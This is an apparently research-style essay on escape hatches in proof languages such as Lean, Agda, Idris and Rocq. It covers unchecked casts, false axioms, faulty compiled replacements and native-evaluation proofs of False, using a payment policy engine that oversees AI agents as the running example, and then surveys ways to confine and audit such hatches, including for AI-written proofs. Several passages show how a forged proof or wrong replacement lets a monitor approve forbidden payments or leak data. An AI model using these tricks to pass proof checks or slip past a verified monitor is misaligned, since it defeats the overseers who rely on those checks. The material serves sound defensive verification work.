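The number 70 has the same compiled form as an `ApprovedCall`, so `dispatch forged` pays 70. Lean also requires every caller to be marked `unsafe`, but a programmer can hide the cast behind an opaque constant, as `partial` hides its loop. Lean's logic stays consistent because the kernel treats the constant only as some unspecified `ApprovedCall`, and such values exist (a payment of 0 is one). One can even prove that the constant's amount is at most 40, yet the program still pays 70. If the programmer had cast a string instead of a number, the program would treat the string's memory address as the address of a very large number, which would also break memory safety.

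A false axiom gets the same payment through by another route:

```lean
axiom allPermitted : ∀ amount : Nat, permits amount = true
```

The expression `dispatch ⟨70, allPermitted 70⟩` passes the type checker and pays 70. But the kernel can also calculate that `permits 70` is false. Together with the axiom `allPermitted`, this proves true = false, and every other statement follows, so the damage extends beyond payments. For example, Lean's array lookup can take a proof that a position exists and skip the bounds check at run time. With the axiom, a programmer can "prove" that an array of three items has a seventh, and the program reads whatever is in memory there.

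The third route adds one line, `@[extern "permits_c"]`, before the definition of `permits` and leaves the Lean code above unchanged. The line tells the compiler to call the C function `permits_c` instead. Suppose that function stores the amount in 32 bits, which hold numbers only up to 4,294,967,295. An amount of 4,294,967,336 wraps around to 40, so the function returns true. `handle` then builds an `ApprovedCall` and pays out more than four billion. Every theorem about `permits` is still correct, and there is no false axiom to find.

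For control software, the wrong replacement is probably the most dangerous of the three, because the C function runs on every request. An agent can trigger the error just by proposing a number that the function handles incorrectly, whereas the coercion and the axiom do harm only where someone writes code that uses them.

### Escape hatches by the check they remove

| What the hatch removes | Names | Logic | Memory safety | Match with the running code |
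|---|---|---|---|---|
| The need for a proof | Lean `axiom`, `sorry`; Agda `postulate`; Rocq `Axiom`, `admit`; F* `assume`, `admit` | Broken if the statement is false | At risk if the program relies on the false statement | Unaffected |
| The comparison of types | Idris `believe_me`; Haskell `unsafeCoerce`; Lean `unsafeCast`; OCaml `Obj.magic` | Broken in Idris; intact in Lean, which bars the cast from proofs | At risk | At risk |
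| Termination, positivity or universe checks | Idris `assert_total`; Agda `TERMINATING`; Rocq `Unset Guard Checking` | At risk | At risk once the compiler erases a false proof | Unaffected |
| Compilation of the proved definition | Lean `implemented_by`, `extern`; foreign functions in the other languages | Intact without native evaluation | At risk | At risk |
| The kernel's own calculation | Lean `native_decide`; Rocq `native_compute` | Broken if the compiled code gives a wrong answer | At risk if the program relies on a false result | Unaffected, but the proof depends on it |

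**Missing proofs.** Programmers use `sorry` and `admit` to leave a gap while they work on another part of a proof. The gap is harmless if the statement is true, but until someone proves it, it has the same standing as `allPermitted`. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Foreign Function Interface*, the `#eval` command will not run code that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly, because the program could crash. Programmers can override this by writing `#eval!`.

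Idris's `believe_me` turns a value of any type into a value of any other. Idris's *module Builtin*, the source code that defines it, warns of "segfaults or worse". It also works in proofs, where `believe_me ()` counts as a proof of False. Requiring every definition to be total doesn't exclude `believe_me`, because Idris's *Builtin*, the documentation of the same module, lists it as total.

*Unsafe declarations*, a chapter of the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, explains that Lean proofs may not use `unsafe` code, which can cast values, compare memory addresses and loop forever. Haskell is already inconsistent as a logic, because an endless loop can have any type, so `unsafeCoerce` doesn't introduce the inconsistency. But an endless loop never produces a value, while `unsafeCoerce` can return one of the wrong type, which the program then continues to use.

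`Obj.magic` is an unchecked coercion in OCaml, the language into which Rocq often translates verified programs. OCaml's type system is weaker than Rocq's and cannot express some of the original program's types, so the translator inserts `Obj.magic` in those places to make the code compile. This is reasonable because Rocq has already checked the types. But handwritten OCaml code that calls the translated program can pass in data that violates a condition the proof relied on, and OCaml's type checker will not always catch the error.

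Termination, positivity and universe checks keep non-terminating proofs out of the logic. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) added commands that let Rocq users turn off each check separately. For example, `Unset Universe Checking` gives `Type` the type `Type`, which makes Girard's paradox possible.

Other hatches apply to a single expression. Idris has `assert_total`, which declares that an expression covers every case and terminates, and `assert_smaller`, which declares that the argument of a recursive call has shrunk. The Idris Community's tutorial uses `assert_smaller` in a function that makes n copies of a value, where n is an 8-bit number. The function calls itself on n − 1 and stops at 0, so it always terminates, but Idris can't confirm this because it has no information about how built-in numbers work. Idris accepts the assertion without checking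 it, so the programmer has to be right. It would also accept the assertion if the function subtracted 2 each time, but a call starting from 5 would then continue with 3 and 1, wrap around to 255 and never reach 0.

Some settings are dangerous only in combination. Agda's documentation gives the example of the options `--cubical` and `--with-K`. `--cubical` lets users prove that equivalent types are equal, so the Boolean type equals itself in two ways, one that leaves true and false alone and one that swaps them. `--with-K` adds the rule that a thing can equal itself in only one way. Either option can be part of a consistent logic, but using both produces a contradiction.

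`implemented_by` makes Lean's compiler use another Lean function in place of the one in the proofs, and `extern` does the same with a function written outside Lean, usually in C. According to Lean's documentation, nothing checks that an `implemented_by` replacement is equivalent to the original.

Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, gives a small example that involves no axiom or coercion. A constant is 0 by definition, but its replacement returns 6. Lean correctly proves that position 0 exists in an array of three items, but the compiled program uses the replacement and reads position 6.

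A C function can also return the right answer but mismanage memory. Lean counts how many parts of a program still use an object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. By default, a C function must release each object it receives exactly once, or pass it to code that will. If it releases an object twice, another part of the program may keep reading memory that now holds something else.

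Both attributes are visible in the source code, but a program running inside Lean's compiler can replace a function's compiled form without using either attribute. Mac Malone, who disagreed with Carneiro about whether Lean should be called memory-safe, pointed this out. Carneiro answered that this takes conspicuous code and that the aim was to prevent accidents rather than stop malicious authors. That was a fair position for a team of volunteers in 2023, but it is less reassuring if an AI system writes the code and is rewarded whenever the proof passes.

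### How compiled code gets back into the logic

A wrong replacement doesn't affect the logic as long as the kernel does its own calculations. To prove that `permits 30` is true, the kernel substitutes 30 into the definition and simplifies the result. This is dependable but can be very slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it and accepts the answer without checking it in the kernel.

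Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analysed tournaments of the Pokémon card game. They wanted to prove that certain mixtures of 14 decks form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by choosing differently. The kernel either failed to do the calculations or ran out of time, because it could not efficiently simplify the function they used to go through the decks. Of their 2,627 theorems, 145 therefore depend on native evaluation, including all those about equilibria. Rewriting the calculations would make kernel checking possible, but they expect that to take a lot of work.

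With native evaluation, the faulty C version of `permits` leads to a proof of False:

1. A programmer asks Lean to prove `permits 4294967336 = true` by native evaluation.
2. Lean runs the compiled code, which calls the C function. The function returns true, and Lean accepts the statement.
3. The kernel calculates from the definition that `permits 4294967336` is false.
4. The two results together give true = false.

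This works only if Lean has loaded a compiled library that contains the C function, but it requires no other special access. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore counts every `implemented_by` and `extern` in the libraries as part of the trusted computing base of general native evaluation. Carneiro calls every `implemented_by` "effectively an axiom" in a proof that uses native evaluation. He also points out that a contradiction breaks the language's memory safety.

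Native evaluation is sometimes the only way to prove anything. Kiriha (2026), in *How to prove theorem about hashes/string/metaprogramming?*, wanted to prove which number a built-in hash function returns for two zeros. The function is an opaque constant implemented in C, so the kernel has no definition to calculate with. In one respect this is safer than `permits`, because there is no definition for the C code to contradict. The C code only has to return the same answer for the same input.

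### A function with two answers

In October 2023, Carneiro reported a case where the code did not meet that condition. His function asked the operating system for a random byte and returned true if the byte was at least 128. The function took no input, so in Lean's logic it was a fixed value, either true or false. Carneiro had Lean evaluate it natively in two separate theorems, one stating that it was false and the other that it was true. On average, Lean accepted both theorems in one attempt out of four, which gave him a proof of False.

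Lean normally prevents this by giving code with side effects a different type from ordinary functions. Internally, such code takes the state of the outside world as an input and returns a new state. But Lean represented the state by a type with a single value, which any code could supply. Carneiro's function supplied that value, so it had the type of an ordinary function despite its side effects.

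The more serious fault was that Lean reported no axioms for the proof. Native evaluation normally added an axiom to the list, but Carneiro had called the underlying mechanism directly, and the kernel treated the compiled code's answer as one of its own calculations. The developers added an axiom that every use of the mechanism depends on. The first version stated False, to signal that using the mechanism removed all guarantees. Carneiro soon noticed that automated tools were using this axiom very effectively, since any statement follows from False, and the developers replaced it with a harmless true statement.

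He also posted a variant that attached the random function to an opaque constant with `implemented_by`. Every feature worked as intended in this variant, and he wrote that the contradiction was his own fault because he had chosen a replacement that does not behave like a fixed value.

The weakness in the type of the outside world lasted longer. *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) collects ways of deriving a contradiction from native evaluation. One, contributed by Robin Arnez, reads a counter of the work Lean has done so far, and it doesn't depend on luck because the counter keeps rising. It still worked in July 2025, when Cameron Zwarich had a fix in progress. Zwarich wanted to prioritize faults that AI systems were likely to come across while training on Lean's mathematical library over those that only a deliberate attacker would look for. Rute thought bad `implemented_by`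 replacements were the most likely problem in practice, but said the developers fix them as soon as anyone finds one.

### Replacements that differ at the edges

Two later cases fit Rute's description. In both, the replacement was part of Lean's own library and agreed with the definition on ordinary inputs.

cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, found the first in a function that combines the items of an array, for instance by adding them up. A caller can specify where to stop. For the items 1, 2 and 3 and a stopping point of 5, the definition stopped at the end of the array and returned 6. The fast replacement treated the stopping point as invalid and returned the starting value, 0. The developers had a repair ready within the hour. The next day another user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found inputs that made the repaired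 version crash.

Trail of Bits, a security company, made the second case public in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The company was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found a fault in the low-level function that extracts part of a string. Lean defines strings in its logic as sequences of bytes, but compiled programs use a separate, faster version. When a caller asked for a single byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Native evaluation could therefore "prove" that the result was not empty, while ordinary evaluation proved that it was. From this contradiction, the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

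Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of axioms for the proof included one from native evaluation, so anyone who checked the list could have seen that the proof relied on compiled code. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and one for the remaining disagreement five days later.

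The consequences for control software don't depend on native evaluation. Suppose a monitor had used this function to pass on one byte of a secret document, with a theorem that it never passes on more. The theorem would have been valid and its proof would have needed no unusual axiom, but an agent that could choose the position could have obtained the whole document.

Ramos and Soria acknowledge that one bug in Lean's code generator could invalidate all 145 of their native proofs, and say that no such bugs have been reported in practice. That may be true of the operations they used, but it is too strong as reassurance about native evaluation in general. A faulty replacement has the same effect as a faulty code generator, and users had reported a faulty replacement only months earlier.

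Lean 4.29.0 made such proofs easier to inspect (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*). Previously, the kernel called the compiled code, and a general axiom covered every result. Now the tactic runs the code before involving the kernel and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom that states this one result. The axiom can still be false, but a reader can see exactly which calculation the proof trusts and jump to the place where the axiom was added.

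### Why programmers use escape hatches

Speed is the most common reason. Lean defines an array as a wrapper around a list, but compiled code replaces it with a continuous block of memory (see the discussion started by Wieser (2023), *Understanding the docstring for docs#Array.data*). The definition is convenient for proofs, but in a running program, finding the millionth item of a list takes about a million steps, compared with one for the block of memory.

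Lean's documentation on `implemented_by` gives another example, a function that tests whether two arrays are equal. The replacement first compares their memory addresses. If the addresses match, the arrays must be equal, and the program can skip comparing their items. The logical definition can't include this shortcut because values in Lean's logic have no addresses.

Hardware and existing libraries are the other main reasons for using escape hatches. A mathematical definition can't receive requests from a network or send payments, so a monitor that does both must at some point call the operating system, usually through C. It may also need an encryption library, and one that specialists have tested for years is a better choice than a new version in Lean. Rust's *unsafe keyword* gives similar reasons for the corresponding feature in Rust, which has no dependent types. A better type system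 would not remove these needs, because they come from the machine.

Some escape hatches assert facts that the logic cannot prove. An Idris library for comparing machine integers needs the rule that if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. The comparison is a built-in operation with no definition in Idris, so the library asserts the rule with an unchecked coercion. Other escape hatches allow definitions that the logic forbids. Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs, uses such a data type and marks it `unsafe`. This puts no theorem at risk, because the kernel checks every proof that Aesop finds.

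A programmer who only wants faster code can often use Lean's `csimp` attribute, which requires a proof that the replacement equals the original. But `csimp` does not work for `unsafe` replacements such as the one that compares addresses. For the faulty array function, cmlsharp suggested a theorem that the two versions agree whenever the array is small enough for the computer to address. According to Lean's documentation, every array meets this condition, but that cannot be proved in Lean.

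When developers can't prove something, they can still test it. Until recently, Lean's floating-point numbers, the usual approximation of fractions on a computer, were opaque, so programmers could not prove what adding two of them gives. Lean's developers have now given them a logical definition and compared it with the native code on a set of test cases. Programmers can therefore prove much more, but those theorems hold for the running program only if the definition and the native code also agree on the untested inputs.

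## How can a language forbid or confine its escape hatches?

Programmers need escape hatches for speed and hardware access, so a practical language cannot remove them all. It can forbid them in chosen files, mark the code that uses them, check unproved claims while the program runs, or rely on a separate proof about the unsafe code.

### A ban on whole files

Agda programs consist of modules, usually one per file. If a module uses the option `--safe`, Agda rejects it when it contains any feature from a fixed list. According to Agda's documentation, the list includes:

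- postulates, unfinished proofs and functions with missing cases;
- every setting that turns off the termination, positivity or universe checks;
- the `INJECTIVE` instruction, which makes Agda assume that a function never gives the same result for two different inputs;
- combinations of options that are known to produce a contradiction;
- the `COMPILE` instruction, which can change what a definition does in the compiled program;
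- system calls during type checking.

The `INJECTIVE` pragma shows why the list has to be long. The payment policy `permits` returns true for both 30 and 40. If a programmer declared it injective, Agda would accept a proof that 30 equals 40, even though the program contains no postulate, loop or coercion.

Agda requires every module that a safe module imports, directly or indirectly, to be safe too, because otherwise a safe module could import a false postulate. Agda's *Command-line options* uses the term "coinfective" for an option that spreads to imported modules in this way. A violation produces an error that users cannot switch off. Other options are "infective", so if a module uses one, every module that imports it must use that option too. One infective option is `--rewriting`, which lets programmers add their own rules for simplifying expressions.

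Safe code, however, cannot reach the outside world by itself. To call a payment service, an Agda program declares the function as a postulate and uses `COMPILE` to connect it to foreign code, and `--safe` forbids both steps. A developer therefore has to split a policy engine into two modules. `Policy` decides which payments to permit and can use `--safe`. `Main` imports `Policy`, receives requests and makes payments, so it cannot use the flag.

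This division leaves a gap, because `--safe` does not restrict the modules that import a safe one. Suppose `Policy` defines a type of approved calls, each with a proof that the policy permits it. `Main` could import `Policy`, postulate that the policy permits a payment of 70, use the postulate to build an approved call, and make the payment. Every theorem in `Policy` would still be valid. A reviewer must therefore read `Main` too, though it may be much shorter than `Policy`.

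The list also covers only known problems. Sized types record a limit on a value's size to help Agda recognize that a function terminates. Agda allowed them under `--safe` until version 2.6.2, whose release notes cite four reports of soundness problems as the reason for the change.

Developers sometimes find that a banned feature is harmless in a restricted form. Agda 2.9.0 added a postulate that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. It is available only in code that the compiler erases, and Agda's developers intend it to be usable under `--safe`. According to their documentation, this "should be safe", provided Agda itself has no relevant bugs.

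### A mark that spreads to callers

Lean allows unsafe code in any file but requires the word `unsafe` in front of it. Any definition that refers to an unsafe definition must also be unsafe, and no theorem may be unsafe. A programmer therefore can't use an unsafe definition in a proof, even indirectly. According to *Unsafe declarations*, any properly written checker, not just Lean's own kernel, would report an error if it received an unsafe definition.

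Written out in full, the trick of hiding the forged payment of 70 behind an opaque constant looks like this:

```lean
unsafe def forged : ApprovedCall := unsafeCast (70 : Nat)

-- Lean rejects this definition:
-- def attempt : IO Unit := dispatch forged

instance : Inhabited ApprovedCall := ⟨⟨0, by decide⟩⟩

@[implemented_by forged]
opaque hidden : ApprovedCall

def send : IO Unit := dispatch hidden
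```

Lean rejects `attempt` because it uses `forged` without being marked `unsafe`. Lean accepts `hidden` because the `instance` line supplies a legitimate approved call, a payment of 0. `send` doesn't need to be marked `unsafe`, and it pays 70.

Lean users call this laundering. In *functions that call partial functions not have to be partial* (Inoue, Carneiro and Testa, 2024), Kyle Miller points out that Lean can do it automatically if a programmer writes `unsafe` in front of a single expression. His example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and prints the memory address of its array. Lean proves that the function equals a version without the printing. This is more or less safe because the address doesn't affect the result, but only the programmer has checked that.

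Even experts find some unsafe operations hard to use safely. `unsafeIO` runs code with side effects inside a function that the compiler treats as having none. According to Lean's reference, the compiler may then reorder, repeat or delete the call, or run it when the program starts. If a programmer used it to make a payment, the customer might pay twice, not at all, or before any request arrived.

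Lean still needs laundering, because its arrays and strings rely on replacements for speed. If the `unsafe` mark spread without limit, it would soon cover almost every program, and nobody could prove anything about those programs. With laundering allowed, however, readers can infer little about a function from the absence of `unsafe`. The false axiom `allPermitted` and the faulty C function `permits_c` do not need the mark either.

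### How Idris and Haskell mark code

By default, Idris 2 requires a function to be covering, meaning that it handles every possible input, but not to terminate. A programmer can write `total` before a function to require termination as well, or `partial` to lift both requirements. The line `%default total` makes `total` the default for the functions that follow it.

A total function cannot call one that isn't total, so this mark also spreads to callers. Idris rejects some functions that do terminate, such as quicksort. The programmer must then rewrite the function, supply more detail or, most easily, use `assert_total`. Idris already counts `believe_me` as total, so `%default total` prevents accidental loops but does not stop a programmer from using `believe_me` to convert the number 70 into an approved call.

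Safe Haskell, an extension of the main Haskell compiler, was designed for running code from people whom the user doesn't trust. It divides modules into three kinds:

- A `Safe` module can't use features that break the type system, and can import only `Safe` and `Trustworthy` modules.
- A `Trustworthy` module may use such features internally. Its author vouches that nobody can misuse them through the functions that the module makes available. The compiler does not check this, but users can require that they have explicitly declared their trust in the package the module comes from.
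- An `Unsafe` module has no restrictions, and no `Safe` module can import it.

Suppose an AI agent writes a plug-in for a policy engine. A `Trustworthy` module defines the type of approved calls and exports one function for creating them, which tests the amount first. The module does not export the constructor, which would build an approved call without the test. In ordinary Haskell, the plug-in could still avoid the test by using `unsafeCoerce` to treat the number 70 as an approved call. If the operator requires the plug-in to be `Safe`, the compiler rejects this code because `unsafeCoerce` comes from an `Unsafe` module.

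A `Safe` module can still call C functions if their results have an `IO` type, Haskell's type for code with side effects. A plug-in with an `IO` type could call a payment library directly, without creating an approved call. So the operator should accept only plug-ins whose type excludes side effects or limits them to a short list of permitted operations.

The table shows what passes through each system if the programmer adds no further marks.

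| Escape hatch | Lean, code not marked `unsafe` | Idris 2, under `%default total` | Haskell, `Safe` module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | Accepted only in forms that keep the logic consistent | Rejected, unless hidden by `assert_total` | Accepted |
| Unchecked coercion | Accepted only behind a replacement such as `implemented_by` | Accepted (`believe_me`) | Rejected, but an imported `Trustworthy` module may contain one |
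| Claim without proof | Accepted (`axiom`) | Accepted (`believe_me`) | Accepted, because an endless loop can have any type |
| Foreign function | Accepted (`extern`) | Accepted | Accepted only with an `IO` type |
| Universe that contains itself | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

Lean's rules keep its logic consistent, but memory safety still depends on the correctness of every unsafe function exposed through a safe interface. Safe Haskell instead protects running programs from untrusted modules. It doesn't make Haskell a proof language, since no Haskell type can serve as proof of a theorem.

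### A run-time check in place of a proof

A programmer who cannot finish a proof in Rocq can use `admit`, which accepts the claim without testing it. *Gradual Certified Programming in Coq* (Tanter and Tabareau, 2015) offers a safer substitute that requires no change to Rocq. Its checked cast operator, `?`, tests whether an ordinary value has the required property and, if it does, returns the value with a proof.

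For the type of numbers below 10, the expression `? 5` gives 5 and a proof that 5 is below 10. The expression `? 15` gives a failed cast, which records 15 and the false claim that it is below 10. The program can't extract the 15 and continue, as it could with `admit`, which would leave no sign that the claim was false.

The property must be decidable, which means that some function always terminates and determines whether the property holds for a given value. Rocq rejects the cast if it cannot find such a function. This requirement excludes claims about infinitely many inputs. Tanter and Tabareau give the example of a small arithmetic compiler and the claim that every compiled expression gives the right answer. No cast can test all expressions in advance, but another version of the operator tests each compiled program as the compiler produces it. The test succeeds for 2 + 2 but fails for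 2 − 1, because a bug in the compiler swaps the two numbers. The compiled program calculates 1 − 2, which is 0 in natural numbers, but the correct answer is 1.

The casts also work after Rocq has translated a program into OCaml. Normally, the translation erases the proofs and the conditions they established. Tanter and Tabareau define a division function that accepts only positive divisors, but the OCaml version accepts a divisor of 0 and returns 0. With a cast, the translated program tests the divisor and, if it is 0, stops with the error "Cast has failed".

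These checks have three drawbacks, the first of which is that they can be slow. To check that a fraction is in its lowest terms, the simplest test tries every combination of three numbers up to the larger of the numerator and denominator. For 5/10, this meant more than 1,000 combinations and took about two seconds. A more efficient representation of numbers made the test ten times faster, and a test based on the greatest common divisor gave an immediate answer. But Tanter and Tabareau first had to prove that the faster tests were equivalent to the original condition, so the programmer still has to write some proofs.

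The operator also makes the logic inconsistent, because it represents a failed cast with an axiom that supplies a value of the required type whether or not one exists. A programmer can cast 0 to the type "a number with a proof of False" and extract the proof, so a theorem that depends on this axiom guarantees nothing. Tanter and Tabareau also provide a consistent version, which returns either a checked value or `None`. Every function that uses the result then has to handle `None`, which may mean changing code throughout the program.

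The remaining cost is that the program finds the mistake only when it runs. Suppose a policy engine casts each proposed amount to an approved call and then pays it:

1. The agent proposes 30. The check succeeds, and the engine pays.
2. The agent proposes 70. The check fails, and the engine raises an error before it reaches `pay`.
3. If the surrounding code treats the error as a refusal, the engine continues with the next request. If the error stops the engine, one forbidden request is enough to shut it down. If the surrounding system fails open, the payment of 70 then goes through without a check.

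The engine should also complete every check before it does anything irreversible. If it takes money from one account and then fails a check before crediting another, someone has to reverse the first step.

For a test as simple as `permits`, a cast has no advantage over the earlier function `handle`, which tests the amount and has a separate branch for refusals. Casts are more useful for claims that are hard to prove but easy to check case by case. For example, a developer who has written a fast policy evaluator could run a slow, simple one beside it and compare every answer. Cedar's developers make such comparisons on generated requests before a release. A cast would make the same comparison on each real request, which would require running both versions every time.

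Lemay's language inserts the checks itself, to address a common frustration with dependent types. A function that takes the first item of a list may require a list of length 1 + x when the programmer has one of length x + 1. The lengths are equal, but most type checkers reject the program until the programmer proves it. Lemay's language instead prints a warning and runs the program with a check at that point. If the addition function has a bug and calculates 8 + 1 as 0, the program stops and reports that 1 + 8 is 9 while 8 + 1 is 0. This is more helpful than an ordinary type error, which would not give a value of x for which the lengths differ.

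Lemay proves that a program in the core of his language never gets stuck without such a counterexample. The proof doesn't cover programmer-defined data types, such as the lists in this example, although he conjectures that the result extends to them. Because the language is inconsistent as a logic, its types can't serve as proofs even when there are no warnings. In a policy engine, this approach would help a developer find mistakes early, but it could not replace the theorem that no forbidden call goes out, because the checks cover only the requests that arrive.

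### A proof about the unsafe code

Rust has no dependent types, but its type system prevents most memory errors by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of data. The system is too strict for some basic components, such as locks that let several threads share data. Library authors write these using `unsafe` blocks and provide functions that other programmers can call without such a block. `Trustworthy` modules in Haskell work the same way and rely on the same promise from the author.

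RustBelt, which Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, replaces this promise with a proof in Rocq. It gives each Rust type a precise meaning, which states what memory a value of that type owns and what a program may do with it. The argument then has two parts:

1. For each library with unsafe code, the researchers prove that its functions behave as their types promise, for every permitted way of calling them.
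2. They prove once that any program without unsafe code of its own is memory-safe if it uses only such libraries.

The second part means that users of a verified library do not have to prove anything. While verifying several of Rust's standard components for sharing data, the researchers found a bug in one of them, the lock. Rust's lock gives the thread holding it a token, and the compiler had wrongly inferred that threads could always share this token. For some kinds of data, two threads could therefore change the same value at once, although neither contained unsafe code. Rust's developers corrected the mistake.

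RustBelt's proofs take a lot of expert work, and each new library needs its own. They also cover a simplified model of Rust, so a difference between the model and the real language or library could invalidate the result in practice. And they establish only safety, meaning that programs do not corrupt memory or interfere with each other's data, so a library function that always returned the wrong number could pass.

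A policy engine needs a stronger theorem about its unsafe code than memory safety, which would not expose the 32-bit error in `permits_c`. The theorem must state that `permits_c` and `permits` agree on every amount, and anyone who tried to prove this would discover the error. If the engine refused amounts of 2³² or more before calling the C function, it would be enough to prove that the two functions agree on smaller amounts.

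### Do the restrictions matter if everything is proved?

A programmer who intends to prove every important property might see little point in these restrictions. C has almost none of them, yet people have verified C programs such as the seL4 kernel. The proof only has to establish that each dangerous operation is harmless where it occurs. An engine that could overwrite its ledger but provably never does is as safe as one that can't. If a function changes a sorted list, a proof in any language must show that the list stays sorted, but a proof in C must also show that the pointers still connect the items correctly. On this view, good tools could do most of this extra work automatically, and it would be small compared with the work on the program's own logic.

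This argument is sound for a program with a complete proof, but control software rarely has one. LEANGUARD has a proof for its decision procedure but not for its adapter. Suppose the decision procedure were written in verified C and shared its memory with an unverified component that writes log files. A mistake in the logging code could change the amount spent in the ledger from 60 to 0, and the decision procedure would then approve payments beyond the budget. The proof would depend on no other code changing the ledger, but nothing would enforce this. In a memory-safe language, the logging code could not reach the ledger unless someone had given it access. A developer can get similar protection in C by running the two components as separate processes, but that is also a restriction, enforced by the operating system instead of the language.

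Restrictions also apply to future code. A type checker checks every new version of a program automatically, whereas a proof about C code may need repair after each change. Because Cedar has no loops, one theorem establishes that evaluation terminates for every policy users can write. A policy language based on C would need a new termination proof for each policy.

It is harder to say how much restrictions shorten a proof. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of C. The Lean proofs about Cedar's authorization engine and validator have 3.4 lines for each line of code, while those about its policy analyses have 9.7. The ratio thus varies almost threefold within one language and product, depending on the theorems being proved, and an operating system kernel is a very different program from a policy evaluator. These figures fit the claim that restrictions shorten proofs, but we can't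 tell from them how much of the difference is due to the language.

For control software, restrictions are therefore most justified at the boundary between proved and unproved code. A sensible arrangement is to ban escape hatches from the decision procedure, keep the code that needs them in a few small modules, and prove, or at least check, that what those modules return is correct.

| Strategy | What it stops | What it lets through | Main cost |
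|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (Agda's `--safe`) | All listed hatches, in a module and everything it imports | Hatches in the modules that import it, and problems that nobody has found yet | Safe code cannot call the operating system |
| Mark that spreads (Lean's `unsafe`) | Unsafe code in theorems, and accidental use in ordinary programs | Laundered functions, axioms and foreign code | Reviewers must look for more than the mark |
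| Totality requirement (Idris) | Missing cases and most accidental loops | `believe_me`, assertions of totality and Girard's paradox | Some terminating functions fail the check |
| Module levels (Safe Haskell) | Coercions in untrusted modules | Endless loops, and mistakes in `Trustworthy` modules | Someone must decide which authors to trust |
| Run-time check (Tanter and Tabareau; Lemay) | Use of a value that fails its check | Mistakes that no request has yet exposed | Slower decisions, and errors that the engine must handle |
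| Proof of the unsafe code (RustBelt) | Memory errors in verified libraries and in safe programs that use them | Wrong answers, and differences between the model and the real code | Expert work for each library |

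## How is a finished proof audited, especially one written by an AI?

Lean accepts axioms, replacement functions and unsafe code disguised as safe in ordinary files, so an auditor can't conclude much from a file compiling. The Lean Language Reference describes four further checks, each stricter than the last. Which of them an auditor needs depends on who wrote the proof. The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the proof or its tactics contain bugs. It calls code malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this category.

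### Marks in the editor

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. The marks do not appear while Lean is still checking the proof in the background. This check catches gaps in the theorem's own proof and mistakes by tactics. Building the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance.

They do not catch gaps in the results that the proof relies on. Here the budget theorem about `approve` is unfinished, and a second theorem uses it:

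```lean
theorem approve_sound : WithinBudget := by
  sorry

theorem paymentFits (request : Nat)
    (h : approve 100 60 request = true) : 60 + request ≤ 100 :=
  approve_sound 100 60 request h

#print axioms paymentFits
-- 'paymentFits' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The marks appear beside `paymentFits`, whose own proof is complete, and they would still appear if someone changed `approve` to return true for every request. A reader who relies on the marks alone trusts that whoever wrote each imported file was honest, checked what its theorems mean and declared no unsound axioms.

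### The list of axioms

The last command in the example exposes the gap. `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, whether directly or through other theorems, and `sorryAx` is the axiom by which Lean records an unfinished proof. Lean's manual counts seven standard axioms, but only three of them should appear in the list for a finished proof:

- `propext` states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
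- `Quot.sound` concerns types that treat related values as one. For example, a programmer can define unordered collections as lists whose order doesn't matter. The axiom makes two lists with the same items in a different order equal as collections.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a value of any type that has one, without identifying which. The rule that every proposition is either true or false follows from it. Lean will not compile a function that has to compute with such a value, so the axiom cannot decide a payment in a running engine.

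Proofs by native evaluation also show up in the list. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation, so an audit script that searches only for `Lean.trustCompiler`, the general axiom in older versions, would miss them. A script that permits only the three names above, as LEANGUARD's does, catches both kinds of axiom.

This check assumes that authors are honest and that the command works correctly. Rute (2025) called for a stricter tool that would not use `#print axioms` or the function behind it, because they are user-interface code and may have bugs. The tool would check exported proofs in a trusted kernel and report the axioms behind each declaration. A blanket ban on axioms would not suit everyone, since some people use them legitimately. For example, CombiBench, a set of test problems for AI provers, includes axioms in some of its problems.

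### A second pass through the kernel

When Lean builds a project, it stores the resulting definitions and proofs in files. lean4checker reads these files and sends their contents through the kernel again. This second pass can reject a theorem that the build accepted without a kernel check. A bug in how Lean keeps track of proofs that it imports or processes in parallel could let such a theorem in. Someone could also add one deliberately by writing a tactic, because tactics are programs with access to Lean's internals.

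With the option `--fresh`, lean4checker also replays the imported modules. Without it, users can save time by checking only the modules they name and assuming that the others are correct. The manual recommends running the tool automatically whenever a project changes, partly to deter simple attacks.

A determined attacker can still get past lean4checker, because it does not validate the format of the stored files. More seriously, building a project runs the author's tactics, which can do anything on the computer that the user can do. If those tactics compromise the computer, no later check run on it can be trusted. Replaying a proof also doesn't detect whether the author has used Lean's flexible notation to make the theorem look like a different one.

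### A statement that the author cannot touch

comparator, the strictest of the four checks, keeps the author away from both the theorem statement and the checker. The auditor writes the statement in a trusted file, the challenge, and gives it to comparator together with the proposed proof. comparator then works in four steps:

1. It builds the submission in a sandbox, which protects the rest of the machine from hostile code.
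2. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it validates the format of the data and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both.
4. It confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the challenge.

The independent checker is nanoda, written separately in Rust. An older edition of The Lean Language Reference describes a version of comparator that used only Lean's own kernel. When the auditor runs both checkers, a faulty proof passes only if both accept it. The newest edition also adds "unaligned AI" to the high-risk cases that call for comparator. These already included proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards.

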